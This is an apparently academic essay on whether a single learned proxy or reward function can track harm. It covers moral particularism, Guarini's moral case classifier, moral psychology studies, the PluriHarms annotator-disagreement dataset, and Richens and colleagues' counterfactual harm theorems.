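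The jade example shows that a concept can be usable even when its cases share no single underlying nature. But someone who had learned the word from green jadeite alone would have no reason to apply it to nephrite that looked different. If harm is like jade but covers many more than two kinds, a proxy might need examples of every kind.

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts supervenience, the principle that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this seems to guarantee some true generalisations from non-moral facts to moral verdicts. These might be enormous lists of alternatives that explain nothing, so neither side counts them as principles. A proxy only has to give the right answers, but it still needs a rule much shorter than the full list, because the full list would include all the cases nobody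 has seen. Jackson, Pettit and Smith make it plausible that people have such a rule for moral words, but they don't show that it is simple, or that fitting a score to labelled examples would produce the same rule.

### The same problem with horses

Väyrynen himself argues that shapelessness has little to do with morality. Its defenders point out that one can't predict which new acts count as cruel from a non-evaluative description of the old ones. But philosophers have also notoriously struggled to define "horse" and "red" in other terms. The psychological word "painful" also seems to resist definition without the idea of pain. Biologists classify body structures by their role in development, and a structure can keep that role when its underlying parts change. Removing a gene may make no difference because another gene does the same job, while removing a few cells may badly disrupt development.

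The fact that harm is an evaluative concept does not by itself show that it is unlearnable. Software recognises horses in photographs although nobody has given it a definition. But some concepts that are equally hard to define are harder to learn than others. Horses have a common ancestry and look fairly alike, so a learner can use a few thousand pictures to recognise the next horse. Harms vary much more, and a learner trained on pictures of overdoses would learn very little about recognising harms that involve pensions.

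### Four cases and two features

Holism creates a difficulty for the simplest kind of proxy, which gives each feature a fixed weight and classifies an act as harmful if the weights of the features present add up to more than a threshold. Four cases are enough to show this. Let *p* be 1 if the act causes pain and 0 otherwise, and let *m* be 1 if it has a medical purpose and 0 otherwise.

| Case | *p* | *m* | Harm overall? | *p* − *m* | *p* + *m* − 2*pm* |
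|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A barber trims a customer's hair | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| A bully twists a boy's arm | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| A doctor does a spinal tap to test for meningitis | 1 | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| A doctor numbs a sprained ankle, and the patient, feeling no warning, walks on it and tears a ligament | 0 | 1 | Yes | −1 | 1 |

*Illustration only: the cases are invented.*

Most painless treatment is harmless, but the ankle is an exception because pain would have protected the patient. The four verdicts form an exclusive-or pattern, in which the answer is yes when exactly one of the two features is present.

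No weighted sum classifies all four cases correctly. Let *a* be the weight on pain, *b* the weight on medical purpose, and *t* the threshold. The barber scores 0, the bully *a*, the spinal tap *a* + *b*, and the numbed ankle *b*.

- The two harmful cases must score above the threshold, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. Adding these gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*.
- The two harmless cases must not, so 0 ≤ *t* and *a* + *b* ≤ *t*. Adding these gives *a* + *b* ≤ 2*t*.

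They can't both be true. The proof holds for all values of *a*, *b* and *t*, so using negative weights or moving the threshold doesn't help.

Adding the product *pm* as another term solves the problem. The product is 1 only when both features are present, so it lets the effect of pain depend on the purpose. The score *p* + *m* − 2*pm* is still a single proxy. It comes to 0, 1, 0 and 1 for the four cases in order, so a single threshold of 0.5 classifies them all correctly.

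Without the ankle, the score *p* − *m* would have worked, with the bully at 1 and the other two at 0. So a weighted sum can represent a medical purpose that cancels the badness of pain, but not one that reverses it. Pain changes a case from harmless to harmful when there is no medical purpose, and from harmful to harmless when there is one, but in a weighted sum pain always moves the score in the same direction.

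A developer who had only the barber, the bully and the spinal tap would therefore think that *p* − *m* was perfect, but it would give the ankle the lowest score of all. Including the product *pm* from the start wouldn't be enough. With only those three cases, the weight on *m* could be anything, because the weight on *pm* could offset it in the spinal tap, so the fitted proxy could give either answer about the ankle. Adding *pm* lets the proxy represent the right rule, but the developer still needs a case like the ankle to rule out the others.

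The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features have 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. A proxy with a separate term for each combination could fit any set of verdicts, even random ones. Like the bare list of games, it would give no basis for judging a new combination. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, argue similarly that people can have moral skill only if a finite number of considerations matter and other facts switch them on and off in regular ways.

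So the variety in what makes things harmful rules out a proxy that adds up separate features, but it doesn't rule out all proxies. A probe is also a weighted sum, but it adds up a network's activations. If the network has already computed something like *pm* from the text, a probe can use it like any other feature. Whether language models compute anything like this for harm is an empirical question.

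### Guarini's moral case classifier

Jackson, Pettit and Smith challenged particularists to explain how anyone learns right from wrong without principles, and Dancy suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how. The philosopher Marcello Guarini took up the suggestion, and his *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013) describes a small network that labels situations permissible or impermissible. In every situation, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with motives or consequences specified. For example, killing to make money is impermissible, while killing in self-defence and to protect the innocent, with many lives saved, is permissible.

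The network takes in a case one phrase at a time. Eight input units receive a numerical code for the phrase, 24 hidden units combine it with a stored copy of their previous state, and a single output unit gives the verdict. The 18 possible phrases cover the two people, the two actions, six motives and eight consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. It learned much faster when it received a target verdict after each part of a case rather than only at the end, and some networks couldn't learn the task any other way.

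Guarini trained the network on four cases in which someone kills to escape a burden imposed by another person, labelled impermissible, and four in which someone allows a death for the same reason, labelled permissible. The network followed this pattern in all 66 new cases of these kinds, 33 of each. It also classified the bare case "Jill kills Jack", which was not in the training set, as impermissible. When Guarini replaced the action with a code the network had not been trained on, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained her freedom, the network classified the case as permissible.

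He then examined the hidden units, which produce 24 numbers for each case. These numbers can be treated as a point in 24-dimensional space. Along the direction in which the points varied most, all the permissible cases lay on one side of zero and all the impermissible ones on the other. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end. The network had received no information about which cases were alike, but it produced a measure of similarity as a by-product of learning the verdicts. This partly answers Tsu's demand for such a measure.

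The network classified a case of killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible. Guarini was surprised to find that the case lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, on a measure of distance that allows for how spread out each group is. His explanation is that killing counts against the act and freedom from the burden counts in its favour throughout the network, but freedom has more weight at the hidden units and killing has more at the output. He argues that if the network had treated "killing to escape a burden" as one indivisible whole, it would be hard to see why the case should lie near the permissible ones.

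Guarini concludes that the network's behaviour fits what he calls weak contributory standards, on which a feature always pushes in the same direction, but how strongly it pushes depends on the context. He thinks this counts against the more extreme forms of holism. If features had no general tendencies, learners would have to store every case separately, and we would be "massive lookup tables" with nothing to apply to a new situation. But he accepts that the force of one consideration can depend on many others, perhaps too many to list, and he places his view between particularism and its opposite.

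He also has an argument that doesn't depend on the network. A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people inside can get out only by killing him. In a second version they need only wound him badly, and in a third they need only ask him to make an effort. Killing him seems morally much more like wounding him than like asking him. The similarity is easy to explain if killing still counts against the act even when saving everyone outweighs it, but hard to explain if saving everyone reduces the badness of killing to nothing.

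The network is weak evidence about morality. Guarini calls it "crude, simplistic, toy-like", and he supplied the verdicts it learned from. If killing always counts against an act in the training cases, a network that learns them well will treat killing that way too. A network that had learned the four pain cases would have to count pain for some acts and against others, and nobody would take that as proof of holism. The experiment shows only that a single network can learn from a few dozen cases to weigh considerations against one another, and can apply what it has learned to new combinations, without anyone stating a rule.

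However, they were new combinations of familiar phrases. Guarini gave the network the relevant features, so it only had to weigh them, and he recognises how much this leaves out. Rape and slavery both violate a person's autonomy, but a plain description of either may never mention autonomy, and a network trained only on such descriptions might be unable to connect the two. He suggests adding a separate system to extract the missing features, but admits the suggestion is sketchy. An assistant about to delete a file has the same problem, because the command includes the file's name but not whether another copy exists.

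## Do people judge harm by one standard?

Guarini supplied all the verdicts his network learned from, but developers of harm proxies usually collect labels from many people. A proxy can be no more consistent than the judgements it is fitted to. If people weigh considerations differently for overdoses than for pensions, or split evenly on whether a case is harmful, a proxy that fits their labels well will reproduce the inconsistency or average over it.

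### One template or several concerns

Psychologists disagree about whether people use a single standard for all moral judgements. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) hold that people compare acts with a mental template of harm, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a blog post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they add that the more closely an act matches the template, the more strongly people condemn it. The template includes the agent's intentions, which most philosophical accounts of harm leave out.

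*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) sets out the rival view that several separate concerns underlie moral judgement. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, often called purity. Suffering triggers the concern with care, while incest or drinking urine triggers the concern with purity, even if nobody gets hurt. If people object to someone burning a flag in private, a moral foundations theorist would say they object to the disloyalty, while a supporter of dyadic morality would say they see the flag or the nation as a victim.

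*When ignorance is no excuse* (Young and Saxe, 2011) reports the best-known experiments supporting the view that harm and impurity are separate moral concerns. In four experiments, 822 people judged harmful or impure acts that someone did either deliberately or by accident. They thought poisoning a colleague's coffee was much less wrong if it was an accident, but rinsing one's mouth with urine was only slightly less wrong. Innocent intentions seemed to excuse harm far more than impurity, which suggested that people use different mental systems to judge the two.

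However, the experiments used only two harmful acts and four impure ones. Gray and Keeney objected in 2015 that the impure acts in such research are also stranger and less serious, which might explain the result. In 2020, Kupfer and colleagues matched the acts more closely. For example, someone leaves a full lift after either farting or pressing every button. With 237 participants and 14 such scenarios, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of act in how much intent mattered.

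Sweetman and McManus (2026), in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, repeated that experiment with 226 people and 70 scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated deliberate acts 2.14 points more wrong than accidental ones on average, and this gap was 0.49 points wider for harmful acts than for impure ones. The difference between harmful and impure acts is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it remained when they adjusted for how strange the acts seemed. The 2020 experiment used so few scenarios that, by their calculation, it had at most a 25% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. So intent probably counts for more in some domains than in others. But as they acknowledge, a single system that adjusts its weights to the domain would produce the same result as several systems.

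Sweetman and McManus also asked people how harmful each act was, which is closer to what developers ask their annotators. On average, people rated the impure acts as harmful as the supposedly harmful ones. Sweetman and McManus suggest that this may be because many of the harmful acts, such as jumping a queue, were mainly unpleasant for other people, as were many of the impure ones. A more worrying result for a harm proxy is that people rated acts a full point more harmful when they were deliberate, even though pulling a train's emergency brake, for example, delays the passengers just as much when someone does it by accident. This fits Bradley's suspicion that people are readier to see harm where they see wrongdoing, and a proxy fitted to such ratings would partly measure malice.

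### The case for a shared template

If everyone judges by harm, supporters of dyadic morality need to explain why people disagree so much about politics. Jake Womick, Emily Kubin and colleagues think people disagree because they make different assumptions about who is vulnerable. *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) describes their research, in which 932 participants rated the vulnerability of various targets. Liberals gave higher ratings than conservatives to the environment and marginalised groups, while conservatives gave higher ratings to powerful people and the divine. Both groups rated immigrants as more vulnerable than chief executives, but the gap was much wider among liberals.

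In the main experiment, 506 people read the same story about a wealthy executive who refuses to give money to a homeless person. Before judging the refusal, some wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable, others wrote about how the homeless person might be, and a control group only read the story. Thinking about the executive's vulnerability made people judge the refusal less harshly, and thinking about the homeless person's made them judge it more harshly.

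A moral foundations theorist could accept all of this, since care is one of the foundations and the story is about someone in need. Another of the studies, which asked 484 people about eight political issues, is a better test. Assumptions about vulnerability predicted their opinions on the environment and marginalised groups much better than moral foundations did. All of this research took place in the United States with mostly white participants, so it provides little evidence about whether the template is universal.

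The main objection to dyadic morality comes from Haidt, Graham and Ditto, who replied to Schein and Gray's post on the same blog. They distinguish the strong claim that all morality is about harm from the weak claim that harm matters most, and argue that Schein and Gray's experiments support only the weak one. They also criticise the experiments for having between 79 and 111 participants and for counting political moderates as conservatives. The newer studies are mostly much larger, but another of the critics' objections still applies. If "harm" includes offences against institutions and the sacred, it is hard to think of a moral concern that wouldn't count as harm. Haidt, Graham and Ditto accept that harm is the most common moral concern in Western cultures, and that people tend to imagine a victim when none is obvious.

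*Values in Context* (2024) reports that the foundations in moral foundations theory may be better at predicting which side of an issue people take than whether they regard it as a moral issue. Some foundations, such as authority, may reflect convention instead of morality.

The dispute matters less for harm proxies than it might seem. Even if Schein and Gray are right, people who share a template but see different victims will label the same case differently. If Haidt and Graham are right, annotators could still agree about harm if they separated it from their other concerns when asked about it. The ratings of impure acts suggest that annotators may not separate them.

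### Variation between contexts and between people

Labels can vary because one person weighs the same feature differently in different contexts, or because different people judge the same case differently. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, find both kinds of variation in research on intent. How much people care about what a wrongdoer meant depends on the situation, and some people care more than others. Kupfer et al. suggest that the variation across situations is useful, because people adjust the weight they give intent according to the advantages and disadvantages of considering it.

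A single proxy can handle weights that depend on context, because the context is one of its inputs, as medical purpose was in the four pain cases. But people can disagree about the same request. If Ana labels it harmful and Ben labels it harmless, no function of the request alone can agree with both. The proxy would also need an input specifying whose judgement to predict, just as it would need the baseline if Norcross is right about harm.

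### PluriHarms

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of disagreement directly. They wanted borderline requests to AI systems, because most safety datasets consist largely of clear cases. They started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, ranging from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. For a prompt about locks, the most benign version might be a question about how pin tumbler locks work, and the most harmful a request for a quick, quiet way to pick one without leaving a trace.

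This gave them 62,612 prompts. Other models tagged each prompt with the kinds of harmful action and effect it might involve and the values at stake, such as privacy or fairness. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies a selection and keeps the better versions, then chose 150 prompts that covered a wide range of these features. The researchers set it to take 64% of the prompts from the three middle levels of harm and 1% from each end.

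The researchers recruited annotators in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of 202 people who passed a reading test, the first 108 to sign up took part, and eight were excluded for failing attention checks. The remaining 100 people each rated all 150 prompts, giving 15,000 ratings. For each prompt, they had to imagine an AI assistant answering the request helpfully and accurately, consider how the user might misuse the answer, and rate the harm it could cause from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about how to traffic children across borders.

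People largely agreed about the obvious cases. Among six additional prompts from other collections, the three plainly harmful ones received an average rating of 92 and the three plainly benign ones an average of 7. People disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One of the most divisive was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

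Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm, crime, basic rights or duties of fairness received higher ratings. Those involving psychological harm, social harm, or cultural diversity and inclusion received lower ratings, other features being equal. Li and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to immediate, tangible dangers than to psychological or institutional ones. A proxy fitted to these ratings would do the same, whether or not the psychological harm was actually smaller.

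The annotators' traits explained much less, about 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher ratings, while male, liberal or more educated annotators tended to give lower ones. Some traits also changed how people responded to particular prompts, but these effects were very small. For instance, political affiliation affected how much weight people gave to harm to children.

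Li and colleagues then tested whether models could predict individual people's ratings. They used 100 prompts for fitting and 50 for testing, and measured how far each prediction was from the person's actual rating. The table gives the average error in points on the 100-point scale.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shown the person's own 100 ratings | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1, shown a written summary of the person's values | 23.3 |
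| GPT-4.1, shown the average of everyone's ratings | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1, shown no ratings | 26.3 |
| WildGuard, a specialised safety classifier, using its probabilities | 36.4 |
| Random guessing | 38.6 |
| WildGuard, using its yes-or-no labels | 40.3 |

Showing GPT-4.1 the average ratings hardly helped, but showing it the person's own ratings instead cut the error by almost a quarter. GPT-5 did about equally well, with an error of 19.5. A person's past ratings therefore contain useful information that the group average doesn't. Even so, an error of nearly 20 points can put many borderline prompts on the wrong side of a threshold.

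### What averaging does to a split

Suppose ten people rate four cases from 0 to 100, and a developer flags any case whose average is above 60.

| Case | Ratings | Average | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten ratings of 50 | 50 | No |
| B | Five of 10, five of 90 | 50 | No |
| C | Four of 10, six of 90 | 58 | No |
| D | Three of 10, seven of 90 | 66 | Yes |

*Illustration only: the ratings are invented.*

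Cases A and B have the same average, but raters are all moderately worried about A and split between low and high scores on B. A proxy that learned to give B a score of 50 would be 40 points away from every rater. Adding more raters wouldn't help if the population is evenly split. C and D differ by one rater, so the verdict on a divisive case can depend on who took part. Comparisons also hide the split. Half the raters would call B more harmful than A and half would call it less harmful, so a reward model fitted to their choices would give the two cases equal scores.

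Real ratings can look rather like B. Over's *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data* describes a study by Clearer Thinking in which 118 Americans rated the immorality of cooking and eating one's own dog after a car had killed it. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average was 3.3, but the two most common answers were 5 (26% of people) and 0 (8%). It also reports that 77% of the study's scenarios received ratings at both extremes. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because with a hundred or so raters, one person choosing each extreme is enough.

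### Noise or several standards?

Developers who average labels usually treat disagreement as noise, assuming that raters share one standard but apply it with some error because of tiredness, haste or misreading. If that is true, averaging is the right thing to do. When errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 ratings will typically be off by only about 2 points. Li and colleagues argue instead that much of the disagreement reflects differences in values and should be preserved.

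Their results are clear evidence that people's ratings differ by more than random error. If random error were the only difference, a person's past ratings would predict their next rating no better than everyone's average does. But better prediction doesn't show that people have different standards of harm. Suppose Ben rates every prompt 15 points higher than Ana does. A model that had seen his past ratings would predict his next one better, even though the two agree completely about which prompts are worse. The effects of people's traits on their ratings of particular prompts are better evidence of different values, because a general habit of giving high ratings wouldn't produce them, but these effects are tiny.

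People may also share a standard and disagree about the facts. On the self-harm question, one rater may picture a nurse working on prevention and another a teenager in danger. Both could think that harm means leaving someone worse off and still give ratings 60 points apart. Womick and Kubin's findings suggest that such differences can last, since 920 people gave very similar vulnerability ratings a week apart. So if people still disagree when they rate the same cases again, they don't necessarily disagree about what harm is.

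Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling raters who made the request, what the assistant answered and what happened next. This should reduce disagreement about the facts but not about what counts as harm. PluriHarms can't distinguish them because its annotators saw only the request and had to guess the rest.

Developers could avoid choosing a single standard by fitting the proxy to each user's judgements. That makes sense when the user would bear the harm, as with advice about their own savings. It makes less sense for another PluriHarms prompt, in which someone wants to make a consulting offer irresistible to top professors even though it would do little for them. A proxy fitted to that user would score the harm to the professors by the standards of the person trying to mislead them.

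## Can one reward function avoid harm after the effects of actions change?

Suppose developers had settled whose judgements to use and which baseline to compare with, and had a proxy that scored every training case correctly. The effects of actions could still change afterwards. A drug might reach patients who respond to it differently, or a storage service might stop keeping backups, so that deleting a file destroys the only copy. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proves that for any fixed reward function of the usual kind, some change like this would make it favour needless harm, even if the system is retrained on the same reward function after the change.

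Reward functions are usually factual objectives, meaning their scores depend only on the context, the action and the outcome that occurred, not on what would have happened otherwise. A reward model fitted to human feedback is also a factual objective, because once training has fixed its weights, it always gives the same context, action and outcome the same score.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

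Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. A reward that counts survivors scores both treatments the same, but doctors would prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

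Expressing that preference requires knowing what would have happened to the same patients without treatment. Richens and colleagues calculate this with a structural causal model. Each variable in the model, such as treatment or survival, has an equation that calculates it from its direct causes and a background factor representing everything the model leaves out. Background factors vary randomly from patient to patient, but for any one patient they and the treatment determine the outcome. One can therefore calculate how a patient would have fared otherwise by keeping the background factors the same, changing the treatment and working through the equations again.

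Here the model has three independent background factors. Half of patients are robust, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Without treatment, patients survive if they are robust. On treatment 1, they survive if they are robust or not resistant. On treatment 2, they survive if they are not allergic. The table follows from these rules.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
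|---|---|---|
| Would live with or without it | 50 | 40 |
| Would die with or without it | 20 | 10 |
| Live only because of it | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of it | 0 | 10 |
| Total survivors | 80 | 80 |

Treatment 2 saves ten more patients than treatment 1, but it kills ten who would have recovered on their own.

### Harm as a difference in utility

The definition of harm in *Counterfactual harm* is a numerical version of the counterfactual comparative account. Let *a* be the action, *x* the context, *y* the outcome and *ā* the baseline action, which here is giving no treatment. Let *U* be the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. Then the harm is

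h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome *y*\* that the baseline action might have led to, with each outcome weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The "max" turns negative differences into 0, so only outcomes that would have been better for the person count. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and suppose a patient died on treatment 2. The death shows that the patient was allergic, but allergy is independent of robustness, so there is still a 50% chance that the patient would have lived untreated. The harm is therefore 0.5. Before treatment, a patient has a 20% chance of dying this way, so the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is 0, because everyone who dies on it would also have died untreated.

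Richens and colleagues then prove an identity:

gain in expected utility over the baseline = expected benefit − expected harm

In the proof, the difference between the two utilities for each patient is a benefit, a harm or zero, so the average difference is the average benefit minus the average harm. Both treatments raise survival from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3. Treatment 1 does this with a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and treatment 2 with a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. A system that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm that comes with an equal benefit.

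### Penalising harm

To make a system avoid harm, Richens and colleagues replace *U* with harm-penalised utility:

V = U − λh

The developer chooses λ, the degree of harm aversion. If λ is 1, an action that adds one unit of expected harm must also add at least two units of expected benefit to be worth taking. Treatment 1 then has an expected value of 0.8 and treatment 2 has 0.7, so the system chooses treatment 1.

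A high λ can also lead to more deaths. If treatment 2 were the only one available, its value would be 0.8 − 0.1λ, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. With any λ above 3, the system would leave everyone untreated, and 50 patients in 100 would die instead of 20. Whoever sets λ has to make a moral judgment about how much worse it is to kill someone than to let them die.

An example about money shows how penalising harm differs from penalising risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to whatever she would have received, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. An assistant with a penalty on variance never makes the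 $10 trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large. The trade can only help Alice, but it leaves the variance of her return unchanged, and the penalty still applies to that variance even though Alice had already accepted it.

With the harm penalty, the assistant makes the trade if λ is about 12 or more. Below that, it still multiplies Alice's investment by 20, because the expected gain is $1,900 and the expected harm is only about $158. The expected harm is small because her original investment would usually have made money. So a system can be averse to harm in this sense and still take gambles that most people would call reckless.

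Richens and colleagues also tried the penalty on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Utility was the improvement in symptoms, and the baseline was no drug. The dose with the best average result was 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ to 100 lowered the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. Accepting 2% less average improvement could cut expected harm by 90%.

The 90% is less impressive than it sounds. The parameters listed in the paper imply an average improvement of about 10.4 points on a standard symptom scale at the higher dose, and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Harm here means only symptoms that are worse than they would have been without the drug, so it excludes side effects. The model assumes that the part of a patient's variation unrelated to the drug would have been the same at any dose, so it cancels out when comparing doses. That may be reasonable,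 but no trial can check it, because nobody can take two different doses at the same time.

### Why a fixed score fails after some change

A developer might try to get the same caution from a factual objective by giving deaths after treatment 2 a lower score than deaths after treatment 1. This works as long as treatment 2 is the harmful one.

Now suppose the factory accidentally swaps the labels. Bottles marked "treatment 1" contain the drug that kills allergic patients, and bottles marked "treatment 2" contain the harmless one. Survival is still 80% for each label and 50% without treatment. The adjusted score still favours "treatment 1", which is now the harmful choice. Retraining the system with the same score doesn't help, because the new records have the same statistics as the old ones.

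No other factual objective would do better. A factual objective's expected value for each label depends only on how often each outcome follows, and the swap leaves those frequencies unchanged. The objective therefore ranks the labels the same way before and after the swap, although the right ranking has reversed. If it ranks one label higher, it is wrong in one of the two situations, and if it scores them equally, it permits the harmful choice in both.

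Theorem 4 of *Counterfactual harm* generalises this argument. An action is needlessly harmful (Richens and colleagues write "strictly harmful") if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is needlessly harmful if some policy that maximises it sometimes takes such an action. The theorem's main condition is that outcomes must matter to the person. For the baseline action and two others, the best outcome of each must be better than the worst outcome of either of the others. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated would violate this condition. When the condition holds, for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes follow from actions makes that objective needlessly harmful.

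Theorem 3 covers the special case in which the objective is the person's own utility. It requires only that the baseline and one other action meet the condition.

The general proof works much like the label swap. Richens and colleagues construct versions of the world in which each action's outcome rates stay the same, but one action does more harm in some versions than in others. They can do this because survival rates show only how many patients live under each action, not whether they are the same patients.

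Theorem 2 shows that harm-penalised utility avoids the problem in every environment if λ is above 0. If another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, its penalised utility would be higher, so the system would have chosen it. The formula stays the same when the labels become wrong, but calculating *h* requires a causal model, and the theorem assumes that this model is correct for the new situation. With the old model, maximising harm-penalised utility would lead to the same wrong bottle as maximising the factual objective. The comparison between the two objectives is therefore uneven, because harm-penalised utility uses information that no amount of outcome data could supply.

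### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that a bad change exists, but it doesn't show that such a change is likely or set a minimum on the resulting harm. A label swap that leaves every survival rate exactly the same is contrived, because real changes usually alter the statistics too. After many real changes, a factual objective may still not favour needless harm.

The proof of Theorem 3 also relies on a tie. Richens and colleagues construct a situation in which the baseline and a more harmful action have equal expected utility. The person's utility function then permits either action, which is enough to make that function needlessly harmful by their definition. A system that broke ties in favour of the baseline would do no harm there. The proofs also restrict which actions the system can choose between. Without some restriction, a score that always rewarded the baseline action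 would be a counterexample to Theorem 4, because the baseline does no harm compared with itself. Such a score would be useless, since the system would never treat anyone, but it shows that the theorem is a problem only for systems meant to take actions other than the baseline.

Better records would help somewhat. If hospitals noted allergic reactions, a factual objective could penalise the resulting deaths even after the swap, whatever the label on the bottle. But an allergic death isn't always a harm, because half of the allergic patients would have died of the disease anyway. In a population where only patients who were going to die anyway had the allergy, the penalty would be a mistake.

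The result also depends on how harm is defined. The theorem doesn't apply to the temporal account, which compares a person's condition with their earlier one, because a factual objective can make that comparison if the context includes that earlier condition.

The counterfactual account still requires someone to choose a baseline. Richens and colleagues treat that choice as part of the question, as medical researchers do when they ask whether a drug works better than a placebo or than the standard treatment, and give no general method for making it. The choice can reverse which of the two treatments counts as needlessly harmful. Suppose treatment 2 is the standard treatment and therefore the baseline. Of every 100 patients on treatment 1, 20 die, and 16 of those would have survived on treatment 2 because they aren't allergic to it. Treatment 1 now has an expected harm of 0.16, and treatment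 2 has none. Survival rates are the same, so treatment 1 is now the needlessly harmful option, and an agent maximising harm-penalised utility would avoid it.

Even with a baseline, developers rarely have a full causal model. A randomised trial of either treatment would show that 50% of patients survive without it and 80% with it. Patients who die only because of the treatment must be among the 20% who die on it, so the expected harm is at most 0.2. It could also be 0, because everyone who would have survived untreated might be among the 80%. The expected harm is actually 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, but even a larger trial of the same kind could not distinguish them. A cautious developer who penalised the highest possible harm would therefore have to penalise both treatments equally.

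This ignorance matters less when bad outcomes are rare. If 99.9% of patients survive a treatment, it kills at most one in a thousand, whatever would have happened without it. Factual data can therefore show that some actions are nearly harmless, but when the death rate is high, they can't show how many of the deaths the treatment caused.

### Networks that infer causes

The theorem applies even to a network that can work out causes for itself. Given a list of ingredients and a patient's history, such a network might estimate what the drug will do and how the patient would fare without it, then base its score on the difference. The score would still be a factual objective as defined above, because with fixed weights it is a function of the context, the action and the outcome, whatever the network calculates along the way. Some change in the effects of actions would therefore make the score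 favour needless harm.

However, it would be harder to change an action's effects without also changing the network's input. If the swapped bottles carried accurate lists of ingredients, the network would receive different contexts before and after the swap, and it could score both correctly. To leave the input unchanged, the factory would also have to print the wrong ingredients. That would also mislead a pharmacist, or a developer who relied on the list to build a causal model for harm-penalised utility. This argument rests on the definitions and doesn't show that any existing network infers effects from ingredients. But it suggests that a learned proxy's safety depends less on whether it counts as factual than on how much evidence about causes its input contains. For file deletions, that could mean giving the proxy the backup log as well as the command.

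Fixed weights can also become outdated. If researchers discover that a common drug is dangerous in combination with another, a network trained earlier won't reflect the danger in its scores unless someone adds the discovery to its input or retrains it. Retraining the proxy, unlike retraining the system it scores, changes the objective, and the theorem covers only objectives that stay the same.

This also complicates an example from Richens and colleagues, in which an assistant manages Alice's health and its reward includes penalties from clinicians who watch for harmful actions. If the clinicians always apply the same rule when they set penalties, the theorem applies. If they learn of the swapped labels and start judging the same records differently, the reward is no longer a fixed function of those records.

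### Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also define harm with causal models, but they compare the outcome with a default level of utility instead of with the result of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes their utility to be lower than the default. The default can depend on the context, and people may disagree about it. For example, if two people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanising them, Beckers and colleagues would say they disagree about the default.

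Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead, eight seconds from a collision. Bob, the driver, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely, but Bob claims that with a warning he could have steered round the obstacle unhurt. Under the definition in *Counterfactual harm*, the car benefited Bob if the baseline is doing nothing, but harmed him if the baseline is a warning and Bob is right that he could have avoided the obstacle. For Beckers and colleagues, whether the car harmed Bob depends partly on how well off he was entitled to expect to be.

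They also use Halpern's more refined definition of cause. In the simplest sense, an act causes an outcome if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it. Halpern's definition lets us hold some other facts as they actually were when we check this. The loan shark who broke the shopkeeper's legs just before the thugs arrived can therefore count as a cause of the injury. If we hold fixed that the thugs didn't touch the shopkeeper, his legs would have been fine without the loan shark.

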